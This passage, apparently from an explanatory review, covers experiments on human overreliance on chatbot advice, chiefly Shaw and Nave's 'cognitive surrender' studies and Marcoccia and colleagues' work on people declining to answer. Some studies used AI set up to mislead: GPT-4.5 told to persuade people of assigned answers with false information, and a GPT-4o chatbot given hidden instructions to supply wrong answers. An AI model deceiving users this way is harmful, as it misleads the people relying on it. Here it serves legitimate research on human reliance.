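# Large randomized experiments on overreliance on conversational AI advice

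## How experiments measure overreliance on AI advice

Overreliance on AI means following an AI system's wrong advice when one would have done better without it, as when a patient takes the wrong dose of a drug because a chatbot suggested it. Underreliance means rejecting or failing to use correct advice, such as a chatbot's warning about the dose. Automation researchers considered the two together long before chatbots existed. Overreliance took on new importance with conversational systems such as ChatGPT, because the large language models behind them (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce text) give wrong answers that are as fluent as their correct ones.

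The position paper *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats overreliance as a behavior rather than a feeling. Its example is a programmer who accepts AI-written code with a security hole despite having the expertise to act differently.

To measure overreliance, researchers need to know what the AI advised, what the correct answer was and what the person then did. Asking people how much they trust AI is the cheapest way to study the subject, but it provides none of this information. Self-reports also do not predict behaviour very well. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' self-reported reliance on an AI system correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendations, which leaves more than four fifths of the variation unexplained.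 People may also distrust a system and still rely on it to save time or effort. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) complained of invented facts and weak mathematics but used AI heavily.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), one group of participants talked to an assistant that gave wrong advice in four conversations in a row, and they saw the correct answer after each. In the fifth and last conversation, 61% of them still adopted its answer. Yet when asked afterwards how likely they would be to follow such an assistant in real life, they rated it 2.5 out of 7.

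### A trial, step by step

Most experiments consist of trials in which a person answers one question with the help of an AI. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) ran a fairly typical experiment with 400 American crowdworkers. Each person answered two five-option logic questions from the American law school admission test and judged by eye how many beans were in the jars in two photographs. The researchers knew all the correct answers and chose tasks that a search engine could not solve.

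Participants first answered alone and rated their confidence. They then saw advice that OpenAI's GPT-4o had generated in advance, with a recommended answer and a few sentences of reasoning, and answered again. On the logic questions, a random draw decided whether the advice was right or wrong. Correct answers earned a small bonus both before and after the advice, to motivate participants. They answered 36.0% of the logic questions correctly alone and 46.1% after the advice.

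This is an experiment because a random draw alone decides who sees wrong advice. The people who see it therefore do not differ systematically from the people who see right advice, and researchers can attribute a difference in their answers to the advice. Bo and colleagues also preregistered the study, meaning they published their design and analysis plan beforehand, which makes it harder to search the results for a comparison that happens to look good.

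Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that 20 asked participants for a first answer before showing the advice, while four showed the advice together with the question (some studies used both formats). A first answer shows what the person would have said without advice. Bo and colleagues add that crowdworkers who get the advice straight away have little reason to think for themselves, which can artificially raise overreliance. But asking for a first answer may make participants more careful than they usually are, since many people outside the laboratory consult a chatbot before they have formed any view.

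Fogliato and colleagues tested whether it matters when people see the AI's advice. Participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested again, and saw the AI's prediction either from the start or only after making a first guess. The researchers found no clear difference in accuracy. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the data in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* and thought the conclusion should be re-examined, because the best attainable score differed between the two formats.

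### Older research on taking advice

Long before chatbots, psychologists ran experiments in which people answered a question, received advice and could then revise their answer. Sniezek and Buckley (1995) used a version called the judge-advisor system, in which a "judge" makes an estimate, hears from an "advisor" and may then revise the estimate. For numerical questions, the usual measure is the weight of advice, which is the change in a person's estimate divided by the difference between the advice and their first estimate. Someone who guesses 100, hears 200 and settles on 130 has given the advice a weight of 30%.

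When advice comes from one randomly chosen person, the most accurate policy is generally to average it with one's own estimate, which gives the advice a weight of 50%. People tend to give it less. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found average weights of 32% for advisors whose description suggested low quality, 37% for neutral descriptions and 48% for high quality. People do not seem to underweight advice just because they don't know how good the advisor is. In the experiments of *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, participants got feedback after every trial and still favoured their own judgment when nothing justified it.

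Two well-known papers extended this work to machines. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to make forecasts, such as how well business students had done, and then to choose whether their own forecasts (in one study, another participant's) or a statistical model's would determine their bonus. People who had seen the model's forecasts, including its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human forecaster. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) gave everyone the same advice and changed only its stated source. People guessing a person's weight from a photograph moved their guesses an average of 45% of the way toward the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they believed it came from other people.

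The two results conflict less than their names suggest. Dietvorst and colleagues showed in 2015 that seeing an algorithm err makes people less willing to use it. Logg and colleagues point out that later writers often cite that paper as proof of a general distrust of algorithms, even though participants who had seen no errors chose the model more often than the human.

### Planted errors and natural errors

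To observe overreliance, researchers need an AI that is sometimes wrong. They can either plant errors, by making the AI give wrong answers, or let a real model answer the questions and make its own mistakes. Bo and colleagues planted errors by generating a correct and an incorrect piece of advice for each logic question. Jones and colleagues instructed GPT-4.5 to persuade participants of an assigned answer and explicitly allowed it to produce false information.

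Planting errors in the advice makes it easier to tell whether the advice misled participants. Real models tend to fail on particular questions, which people may also find hard, so participants who follow a wrong answer might have gone wrong anyway. With planted errors, some participants see right advice and others see wrong advice on the same question, so the question's difficulty can't explain the difference in their answers. Planting errors also saves a lot of money, because natural errors can be rare. If a model is right 95% of the time, someone who answers 20 questions meets one natural error on average.

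Planting errors makes these experiments less realistic. People would stop using a chatbot that was wrong half the time, and Bo and colleagues warn against reading their accuracy figures as a measure of what people and GPT-4o achieve together. Planted errors may also differ from natural ones. Jones and colleagues observed that their model had trouble defending some of the false positions coherently, which would make those errors easier to spot. Instructing a model to persuade could instead make its errors more convincing than natural ones.

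Natural errors better reflect what users of a given model encounter, though only for that model and set of questions. Planted errors show how people respond to wrong advice, but not how often they receive it. For example, if people adopt 60% of wrong answers and the model is wrong 5% of the time, about 3 in 100 answers will be errors adopted from the AI. This estimate assumes that natural errors are as persuasive as planted ones.

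### What researchers count

When participants give an answer before seeing the AI's advice, a trial can end in eight ways. Raees and Papangelis list all eight, and the last column of the table below gives the simplest interpretation of each.

| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Resisted a wrong answer |
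| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Gained from the advice |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Unclear |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Corrected an error despite the advice |
| Right | Right | Right | Unclear |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Dropped a right answer despite the advice |

Researchers disagree about whether the fifth row is overreliance. It is under the traditional scoring that Raees and Papangelis describe, because the person ends up with a wrong answer that the AI endorsed. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) follows a stricter rule, under which nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI if their first answer matched its advice. With more than two options, a person can also switch from one wrong answer to another. Bo and colleagues count that as overreliance, although it doesn't reduce accuracy.

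The most common figure in discussions of overreliance is the follow rate on wrong answers, the share of wrong AI answers that participants adopt. This rate depends heavily on which trials are counted. Suppose a chatbot would give a wrong answer if asked in each of 100 trials, and participants consult it in 50 of them and adopt its answer in 40. The follow rate can correctly be reported as 80% of the trials with a consultation or 40% of all trials.

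A follow rate also includes people who would have made the same mistake alone. If 60% of people answer a two-option question correctly without AI, the other 40% choose the wrong option. If 55% choose it after wrong advice, the advice accounts for only 15 percentage points of that. A comparison group without AI lets researchers measure this difference. But comparing the groups' overall accuracy combines the people the AI helped with the people it misled, and in an experiment with planted errors, the balance depends on how many errors the researchers planted.

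Switching from a right first answer to a wrong final one comes closest to the definition of overreliance. Some people would have changed their minds without any advice, though, because they were guessing. Jones and colleagues allow for this with a chance baseline of (1 − c)/2, where c is the person's initial confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Under this formula, a completely unsure person would switch half the time by chance, and a certain person would never switch. They chose the last question from among those each participant felt least sure about, so the baseline there averaged 40%. The 61% switch rate for the consistently wrong assistant is clearly higher than that, but less dramatic than it looks without the baseline.

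To test whether people can tell good advice from bad, researchers compare how often people follow each. Someone who follows 80% of both is deferring blindly, while someone who follows 80% of the right advice and 30% of the wrong advice is telling them apart fairly well. But a gap can appear even when people ignore the advice. On two-option questions, people who are right 60% of the time will agree with 60% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice without reading any of it. Guo and colleagues avoid this problem by defining reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own.

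All these figures come from samples, so they vary by chance, and a confidence interval shows by roughly how much. If researchers repeated a study many times, about 95% of the 95% intervals they computed would contain the true value. If 100 people each see one wrong answer and 60% follow it, the interval is roughly 50% to 70%. With 1,000 people, it is about 57% to 63%. Detecting small effects or differences between subgroups takes even larger samples. The studies in Raees and Papangelis's review recruited 309 people on average.

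### When following a wrong answer is reasonable

Following an AI's advice can be reasonable even when the advice turns out to be wrong. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time on two-option questions, a person is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is right. Only the AI is right in 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38 of cases, and only the person is right in 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03. So they disagree in 0.41 of cases, and the AI is right in 0.38/0.41 of these, or about 93%.

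A person who cannot tell in which disagreements the AI is wrong does best by always following it. That raises accuracy from 60% to 95%, but it also means the person follows 100% of the AI's wrong answers. Of every 100 questions, the person gets 38 right that they would have got wrong alone, and 3 wrong that they would have got right.

This argument depends little on the assumption that the AI's errors are independent of the person's. If the AI erred only on questions that the person would have answered correctly, it would still be right in 89% of disagreements (0.40/0.45). Knowledge about the particular question would change the conclusion. Under independence, a person should keep their own answer whenever their chance of being right on that question exceeds 95%, and someone who could identify every case where the AI was wrong and they were right would reach 98% accuracy.

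Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, distinguish "outcome-graded" reliance, which is appropriate if the advice turns out to be right, from "strategy-graded" reliance, which is appropriate if the person had good reason beforehand to expect the AI to do better than they would. They prefer to grade the strategy, partly because outcomes involve luck. For example, two loan applications may be identical in every recorded detail and receive identical advice from the AI, yet one borrower repays and the other defaults. Grading by outcome would make following the advice correct in one case and a mistake in the other.

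This matters for experiments with planted errors. If the AI in the example is right only half the time, it is right in just 0.20/0.50, or 40%, of disagreements, and always following it lowers accuracy from 60% to 50%. Participants usually do not know that the AI is this inaccurate. Those who expect it to be as good as the chatbot they use at home may be acting sensibly on what they know, but the experimenter will still score them as overreliant. The score fairly measures the harm, since these people give wrong answers they would otherwise have avoided, but it is much weaker evidence that they reasoned badly.

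Guo and colleagues compare participants with an ideal decision-maker who sees both answers and chooses between them as well as possible. They split the participants' shortfall into the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely and the loss from following it on the wrong questions. In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues on law school admission questions, participants followed the AI more often than the ideal, but nearly all of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Making them more suspicious of AI in general would presumably not have helped them much.

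### Where chatbots strain the method

Most of these measures were developed for systems that output a single label, such as "genuine review" or "fake review". Ibrahim and colleagues argue that they fit chatbots poorly. A conversation runs over many turns, so there may be no single moment at which a person accepts or rejects the advice. An answer can also be partly right, and some questions, such as those about careers and relationships, have no answer key. Ibrahim and colleagues propose measuring how much of an output people adopt, recording behaviour such as clicks on sources and follow-up questions, and judging reliance by whether users achieve what they wanted.

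Ibrahim and colleagues respond to the objection that there is little evidence of widespread overreliance by arguing that this is partly because valid methods for detecting it are missing. That could explain the lack of evidence, but it isn't evidence that overreliance is widespread. They also propose judging by results, suggesting that overreliance "may be defined" as relying on the model and not achieving the desired outcome. This definition drops the requirement that the advice be wrong, so whether someone counts as overreliant can depend on luck. For example, a job applicant who follows sound interview advice and loses to a stronger candidate would count as overreliant.

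## Reasoning problems with planted AI errors

In the January 2026 preprint *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026), of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, gave people trick reasoning problems and a chatbot they could consult or ignore. On each problem, a random draw decided whether the chatbot's answer was right or wrong. The three preregistered experiments included 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials. Shaw and Nave call their main result "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves. The experiments clearly show that wrong answers from the chatbot made people less accurate, but it is less clear that "surrender" is the right explanation.

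### The problems and the chatbot

The problems follow the pattern of the Cognitive Reflection Test, which Shane Frederick published in 2005. In its best-known item, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the test-taker has to find the price of the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but the answer that comes to mind is 10 cents, which would bring the total to $1.20. Many people already know the original puzzles, so Shaw and Nave used seven reworded ones. Each has a tempting wrong answer and a right answer that takes a little arithmetic, and participants typed in their solutions.

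In the groups with AI, the survey page included ChatGPT, running GPT-4o. Participants could ask it about anything, even Winston Churchill or Pokémon cards, as Shaw said in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026). Hidden instructions controlled only its answer to the problem on the screen. It gave either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation in both cases.

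Making the chat optional brings the experiment closer to ordinary use. Shaw defends the choice in an interview with Dolan (2026), *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, arguing that showing people a ready-made AI answer differs from letting them decide whether to consult one. But participants therefore chose the trials in which they saw advice, and nobody recorded their initial answers before they opened the chat. The chatbot made the same errors that people tend to make alone, so someone who entered its wrong answer may have already thought of it.

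### How often people followed wrong answers

The first experiment took place in a university laboratory with 359 people, 238 of whom were randomly assigned access to the chatbot. The other 121 did not have access.

| | No AI | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the chat (share of all trials) | – | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Followed its answer (share of trials with the chat open) | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |
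| Correct final answer (share of all trials) | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |

The 79.8% follow rate on wrong answers counts only the trials in which people opened the chat. They opened it in 52.8% of the trials with a planted error, so they opened the chat and followed the wrong answer in about 42% of those trials (0.528 × 0.798). Constantin (2026), in *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'*, left out this qualification and reported that people accepted wrong AI answers 80% of the time.

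Even the 42% overstates the damage, because people without AI also got 54.2% of the problems wrong. Access to a wrong chatbot raised that share to 68.5%, reducing accuracy by 14.3 percentage points. If the chatbot made no difference when people left it closed, the whole loss came from the trials in which they opened it, and accuracy in those trials fell by about 27 points (14.3/0.528). So for every 100 times people opened the chat and got a wrong answer, they adopted it about 80 times but had only about 27 fewer right answers than they would have had without AI. The same calculation for right advice gives a gain of about 46 points.

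Shaw and Nave also pooled all three experiments and wrote that correct responding was over 16 times greater when the chatbot was right. That figure is an odds ratio from a statistical model, so it is a poor guide to how much more often people answered correctly. In the first experiment, participants were 2.3 times as likely to answer correctly with right advice available (71.0%) as with wrong advice available (31.5%).

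After the seven problems, participants rated their confidence in their answers from 0 to 100. The average was 77.0 with the chatbot and 65.3 without it, although the chatbot was wrong about half the time. Participants who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not clearly less confident. Part of the increase in confidence was justified, since access to the chatbot also raised average accuracy to about 51%. If the ratings are read as the percentage of answers participants expected to get right, they overestimated their accuracy by about 20 points without the chatbot and about 26 points with it.

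### How accurate a chatbot must be to help

These results make it possible to estimate how often a chatbot has to be right before access to it does more good than harm. Call that share *p*. If people behave as they did in the first experiment, their accuracy with access is 71.0*p* + 31.5(1 − *p*) percent. This equals the unaided accuracy of 45.8% when

*p* = (45.8 − 31.5) / (71.0 − 31.5) = 14.3 / 39.5 ≈ 0.36.

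Access to the chatbot therefore raises accuracy whenever its answers are right more than about 36% of the time. Given sampling error, this threshold could be from roughly the mid-20s to the mid-40s.

The threshold is so low because people did badly on these problems without advice. Right advice could therefore correct many errors, while wrong advice often went to people who would have made the same mistake anyway. Consistent with this, a chatbot that was right half the time raised accuracy in the ordinary conditions of the later experiments, which had no time limit or bonus, from 46.9% to 51.9% in the second experiment and from 42.4% to 49.6% in the third.

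The calculation's main weakness is that it holds behaviour fixed. People would presumably use a chatbot less if they found it was usually wrong and more if they found it excellent. The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally serious, which is fine for puzzles but not for drug doses.

### Time pressure

Shaw and Nave tested whether time pressure makes people rely more on a chatbot. They recruited 485 people, some in the laboratory and most through the online platform Prolific. They randomly assigned 228 of them to a limit of 30 seconds per problem, with late answers counted as wrong, and gave the other 257 unlimited time. Everyone had access to the chatbot on all but one randomly placed problem, which served as the comparison without AI.

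Without AI, time pressure reduced accuracy on the problem from 46.9% to 32.6%. With the chatbot available, accuracy fell by nearly as much, from 51.9% to 38.9%. People under time pressure opened the chatbot in 49.9% of trials, compared with 53.9% for those without a time limit. Once they had opened it, they followed 72.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 74.6% for those without a time limit.

In the pooled data, time pressure lowered accuracy by 13.5 points both without AI and when correct advice was available. This offers little support for Shaw and Nave's conclusion that an accurate chatbot reduces the effect of time pressure. The reduction appears only among people who opened the chat at least twice, whose accuracy with correct advice fell by 8.7 points under time pressure, from 80.0% to 71.3%. These people chose to use the chatbot, so they may differ from the rest in other ways.

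### Pay and feedback

In the third experiment, 238 of 450 online participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and they learned after each problem whether their answer was right. The other 212 received neither the incentives nor the feedback.

Among trials in which people opened the chat, pay and feedback raised the share of wrong answers that people rejected from 20.0% to 42.3%. The share of right answers that people followed also rose, from 87.6% to 92.2%, so pay and feedback did not make people suspicious of every answer.

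The biggest problem with this experiment is that it tested pay and feedback together. Pay may have made people think harder, or feedback may have taught them that the chatbot made mistakes. Extra effort probably explains a good part of the effect, because accuracy also rose on the one problem without AI, from 42.4% to 64.2%. People who have solved a problem themselves can reject a wrong answer without forming any opinion of the chatbot.

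People who do better alone also have less to gain from AI. The paid group got 64.2% of problems right without the chatbot, 81.0% when it was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. At those rates, the chatbot would have to be right 53% of the time for them to do as well with it as without it, compared with 31% for the group without pay or feedback. So although the paid group resisted wrong answers better, a chatbot that was right half the time did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.3% with it. The 53% and 31% figures are rough because each person solved only one problem without AI.

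### Who followed wrong answers

After the problems, participants filled in short questionnaires on their trust in AI and their need for cognition (how much they enjoy effortful thinking). They also took a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The table shows how the odds changed in the first experiment with each standard-deviation increase in these measures. A value above 1 means higher odds.

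| One standard deviation more of | Opening the chat | Following a wrong answer once the chat was open | Answering correctly when the chatbot was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | 1.64 | 3.47 | 0.36 |
| Fluid intelligence | 0.70 (not significant) | 0.23 | 1.96 |
| Need for cognition | 0.65 | 0.74 (not significant) | 1.86 |

Trust was the most consistent of the three predictors. In the second experiment, it again predicted who followed the chatbot, while fluid intelligence and need for cognition did not. In the pooled data, whether the chatbot was right made more difference to accuracy among people with high trust and less among people with high fluid intelligence or need for cognition, though the result for need for cognition was only just significant.

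These traits were not randomly assigned, so the comparisons cannot show that trust caused people to follow wrong answers. Participants also rated their trust after using the chatbot, so relying on it may have raised the trust they reported. The result for intelligence has a simpler explanation, which is that people who are better at such problems are more likely to know the right answer already.

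Other experiments had similar results, though. Jones and colleagues found that people with a low need for cognition were easier for an AI to persuade. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), which tested people searching for information with a chatbot, participants who trusted chatbots more were more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong. With an AI that is nearly always right, the more trusting participants would therefore probably be more accurate overall.

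### Surrender or reasonable deference

Daniel Kahneman popularised the division of thinking into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and effortful. Shaw and Nave add System 3, which is reasoning done outside the brain by an AI. They call it cognitive offloading when a person delegates part of the work, such as a sum to a calculator, but stays in charge of the reasoning. In cognitive surrender, the person adopts the AI's answer without checking it. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave adds that people do this without recognising that they have handed over the decision.

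Shaw and Nave measured surrender and offloading across all trials in which people opened the chat and received a wrong answer from the chatbot. People followed the wrong answer in 73.2% of these trials, which counted as surrender. In 19.7%, they rejected it and answered correctly, which counted as offloading. In the remaining 7.1%, they rejected it but gave another wrong answer.

This is an inference about how people thought, based on their answers. People count as having surrendered even if they had already arrived at the wrong answer of 10 cents and opened the chat to confirm it, or if they read the explanation carefully and found it convincing. People who copied a right answer without reading the explanation are not counted.

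A simpler reading is that people deferred to a tool they had reason to think was good. Nobody had told them that the chatbot was rigged, and in the first two experiments they never learned which answers were right. A participant who expects ChatGPT to solve 95% of such puzzles, and herself only about half, has good reason to follow it when they disagree. Checking its answers would hardly seem worthwhile, because even with the 20-cent bonus, avoiding a 5% chance of error would earn her at most a cent per problem on average, not counting the lottery.

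This would produce most of the main results even without any surrender. Participants' accuracy would rise and fall with the chatbot's, those who trusted it more would follow it more, and access to it would make people more confident.

Shaw and Nave propose a way to tell the two readings apart. They argue that if people defer because they believe the AI is accurate, feedback on each problem should weaken the deference. In the third experiment it apparently did, since the rejection rate doubled. Shaw and Nave give more weight to the finding that people still followed most of the wrong answers, but those participants had seen very little evidence against the chatbot. Each could use it on six problems, and it was wrong on about three. If they opened it half the time, as in the other experiments, they saw one or two of its errors in the whole session. The simpler reading explains less well why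 some people in Jones and colleagues' experiment still followed an assistant after four wrong conversations in a row.

The theory also doesn't fully explain why people accept wrong answers that are so easy to check. Adding 10 cents to $1.10 takes a couple of seconds, yet people gave about 27 fewer right answers for every 100 wrong chatbot answers they looked up. The people who would have given those right answers could solve the problem, and many of them probably thought less because the chatbot was there, so that part of the theory is plausible.

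But saving effort is not necessarily a mistake, and Shaw and Nave agree that surrender need not be irrational. Nave told The Capitol Forum that when the AI is right, "it makes sense to surrender to it", though people have to decide whether to follow it before they know if it is right. Researchers could distinguish surrender from reasonable deference by telling participants the chatbot's true accuracy. If people who knew that it was wrong half the time still followed 80% of its wrong answers, reasonable trust could not explain their behavior.

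### Evidence from other tasks

All three experiments used the same seven trick problems, and Shaw described them to Dolan as a "clean demonstration" of the phenomenon rather than a complete map of how people use AI. The closest independent evidence comes from experiments with other aims. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), participants answered 67.2% of questions correctly when a chatbot named Theta was right and 24.6% when it was wrong. This 42.6-point gap is close to the 39.5-point gap in Shaw and Nave's first experiment. However, Theta's correctness reliably affected participants' confidence in their answers, while in Shaw and Nave's third experiment confidence was about the same whether the chatbot was right or wrong.

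Other researchers have used cognitive surrender to explain behaviour outside the laboratory. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) attributes a decline in students' maths study time and retained knowledge to it, arguing that calculators and search engines saved effort without a similar loss. Shaw and Nave's accuracy scores could not measure a loss of knowledge, which could occur even with a chatbot that was always right. But the loss would also occur if students sensibly used a good tool to finish their homework, so it does not establish that they surrendered.

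Planted errors also don't show what happens when a real model makes its own mistakes. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) instead used a model's own recorded answers and let people decline to answer.

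## Questions the AI almost always gets wrong

Shaw and Nave recorded whether people's answers were right or wrong. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) mainly measured how often people declined to answer, for instance by writing "I don't know", which they call judgment suspension. They ran five experiments with 3,132 participants, using questions that their AI nearly always got wrong. People with access to the AI almost never declined to answer, and they gave far fewer right answers than people without it. The experiments leave little doubt that the bad advice did harm, but it is much less clear that people were unreasonable to follow it.

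### Six questions about films

People with a good AI may stop saying "I don't know" because they have learned the answer. To rule this out, Marcoccia and colleagues looked for questions on which the AI's advice would be bad.

The researchers chose minor visual details in films because language models learn mainly from text, and few people would have described such details online. All five experiments used the same six questions. Participants had to name, for example, the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, Agatha's hairstyle in *The Grand Budapest Hotel* and the vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*.

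The AI was Step 3.5 Flash, a cheap model from the company StepFun, though participants never saw its name. It accepts only text, according to Artificial Analysis' *Step 3.5 Flash 2603 Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. Monica drives a blue Toyota Aygo, but when asked about her car, the AI once said it was an Alfa Romeo and another time a Fiat 500.

These errors fall somewhere between planted and natural ones, because the model made them itself but the researchers picked questions it would get wrong. Almost nobody saw correct advice, so the experiments can only compare people who had the AI with people who didn't. They can't show whether people tell good advice from bad.

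### Declining to answer

In Study 1a, 314 people answered the questions either alone or with the option of sending each one to the AI. Those without AI suspended judgment on 36% of questions, and those with it on 6%. The live model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so Study 1b repeated the experiment with 310 new people, and anyone who asked for advice saw one of three answers the model had given to that question in Study 1a. This time, people suspended judgment on 44% of questions without AI and 3% with it.

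Two of the researchers classified the responses by hand. They counted "I don't know", blank responses and random typing as suspension, and a hesitant guess such as "green?" as an answer. Some suspensions may therefore reflect a lack of effort rather than what participants thought they knew. Participants earned a flat £0.30, so they lost no money by leaving a box blank, and copying the AI's answer was an easy way to fill it.

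Saying "I don't know" can also mean something different when help is available. University of Waterloo's *Access to the Internet makes us less willing to say we know things* describes an older experiment in which Evan Risko's team asked about 100 people general-knowledge questions. Participants were about 5% more likely to say they didn't know an answer when they had internet access, which they then had to use to look it up. They admitted ignorance before getting help, whereas people in the film experiments could ask for help first, and asking may itself have been an admission of ignorance. The 3% in Study 1b is the share of questions people still declined to answer after the chance to ask, so it doesn't measure how often they noticed that they didn't know.

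### Adding money and confidence ratings

Study 2 randomly assigned 812 people to four groups. Two groups could consult the AI and two could not. In each pair, only one group had money at stake, earning 10 cents for a right answer, losing 10 cents for a wrong one and getting nothing for suspending judgment. Everyone rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after each question.

With no money at stake, people answered 27.6% of questions correctly without AI and 10.0% with it. Their average confidence was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. If these ratings are read as the percentage chance of being right, people overestimated their accuracy by 2 points without AI and by about 66 points with it. With money at stake, average confidence was 37.7 without AI and 73.5 with it.

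People who wrote "I don't know" probably rated their confidence near zero, which would lower the average for the group without AI. But this explains little of the gap. Even if every "I don't know" had a rating of zero, the average for the group's remaining answers would be only about 36.

The group without AI or stakes suspended judgment on 17% of questions, far fewer than in the first two studies. Marcoccia and colleagues suspected that asking about confidence had encouraged people to guess. They also worried that participants had forgotten the money, which the instructions mentioned only at the start. In Study 3, with 843 people, they dropped the confidence ratings and repeated the payment rule next to every question.

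Study 4 used the same design but showed the advice to its 853 participants automatically, much as search engines now place AI summaries above their results. The table shows the results of all five studies as percentages of questions.

| Study | Money at stake | Suspended, no AI | Suspended, AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 35.7 | 6.4 | – | – |
| 1b | No | 43.6 | 2.6 | – | – |
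| 2 | No | 17.3 | 1.4 | 27.6 | 10.0 |
| 2 | Yes | 21.1 | 1.8 | 33.4 | 17.3 |
| 3 | No | 31.7 | 1.7 | 27.8 | 10.5 |
| 3 | Yes | 40.7 | 7.8 | 26.9 | 16.0 |
| 4 | No | 34.5 | 1.2 | 27.1 | 7.2 |
| 4 | Yes | 39.3 | 7.1 | 27.1 | 14.3 |

Showing participants the advice without their asking changed little, which is unsurprising because participants in Study 3 had already asked for it on an average of 5.27 of the six questions (88%) when nothing was at stake. Still, Study 4 shows that advice can affect people who didn't seek it out.

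### What the wrong answers replaced

Marcoccia and colleagues scored answers by whether they were correct, not by whether they matched the advice, so they don't report how often people followed wrong advice. The accuracy figures suggest that people did so very often. One of the 18 recorded AI answers was right by the researchers' key, which accepts "green" for the colour of a cartoon turtle. Another, a white uniform with blue trim, was arguably half right, since the key accepts "white". Someone who copied every AI answer would therefore have scored about 6%, or 11% if the uniform answer counted as correct. People who saw the advice automatically and had no money at stake scored 7.2%.

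In those groups of Study 4, the share of wrong answers rose from 38% without AI to 92% with it. Of this 53-point increase, about 33 points came from questions on which people would otherwise have suspended judgment, and 20 from questions they would have got right, which is overreliance in the strict sense. Whether a wrong answer is worse than no answer depends on the situation. In a quiz without stakes it makes no difference, but a patient who knows she doesn't know the dose can ask a pharmacist instead of taking the wrong one.

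The scoring probably exaggerates the loss of right answers. The answer key accepts "a car" for Monica's vehicle, which anyone could guess without having seen the film. A participant who would have typed "a car" without the AI but copied "Fiat 500" from it counts as having lost a right answer. The scoring of the turtle question is also generous, because "green", "brown" and "blue" all count as correct. The published accuracy figures average over all six questions, so readers can't tell from them how much of the loss came from vague guesses.

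### A prediction that failed

Before Studies 2 to 4, Marcoccia and colleagues preregistered the prediction that financial stakes would increase suspension less among people with AI access, a negative interaction effect. They reasoned that people who lose money for wrong answers should decline to answer more often, but that seeing a fluent AI answer would tempt them to respond anyway.

In Study 3, higher stakes raised suspension by 8.9 percentage points without AI and by 6.2 points with it, an interaction of −2.8 points (the figures are rounded). The interaction was −3.4 points in Study 2 and +1.2 in Study 4. None of these differs reliably from zero, so the prediction that AI would weaken the effect of stakes failed in all three studies. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI and stakes acted largely independently, but the estimates are too imprecise to establish that, particularly since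 the effect of stakes was small to begin with, between 4 and 9 points.

The conclusion also depends on measuring the effect in percentage points. In Study 3, monetary stakes increased suspension by less than a third among people without AI, from 31.7% to 40.7%, but more than quadrupled it among people with AI, from 1.7% to 7.8%. In relative terms, the stakes had a larger effect on people with AI, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

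### What the stakes did change

People asked the AI for advice less often when money was at stake. Requests fell from 5.44 to 4.93 out of six in Study 2, and from 5.27 to 4.53 in Study 3. Among people who had access to the AI, the stakes raised accuracy by 5 to 8 points in each of the three studies. The researchers had not preregistered a prediction about accuracy, but the same result in three studies is unlikely to be chance.

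Asking less often can't be the whole explanation. In Study 4 everyone in the AI groups saw the advice, and stakes still doubled their accuracy, from 7.2% to 14.3%. Some people must have seen a wrong answer and rejected it. They may have searched for the right one elsewhere, which the researchers did not record. But people without AI had the same reason to search, and in Studies 3 and 4 their accuracy did not rise when money was at stake. (It did in Study 2, by about 6 points.)

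Shaw and Nave's third experiment combined pay with feedback, so it left open whether pay alone has an effect. Marcoccia and colleagues describe no feedback in their procedure, so their result suggests that pay alone makes people somewhat more careful with an AI's advice.

The payment rule didn't make people careful enough to avoid losses. The results of Study 3 imply an average loss over the six questions of about 3 cents for people without AI and about 36 cents for people with it. Someone who skipped all six questions would have lost nothing. The sums were small, and larger ones might have had more effect.

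### Where the press figures come from

News reports combined results from different experiments. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* is typical, and its figures come from the following groups.

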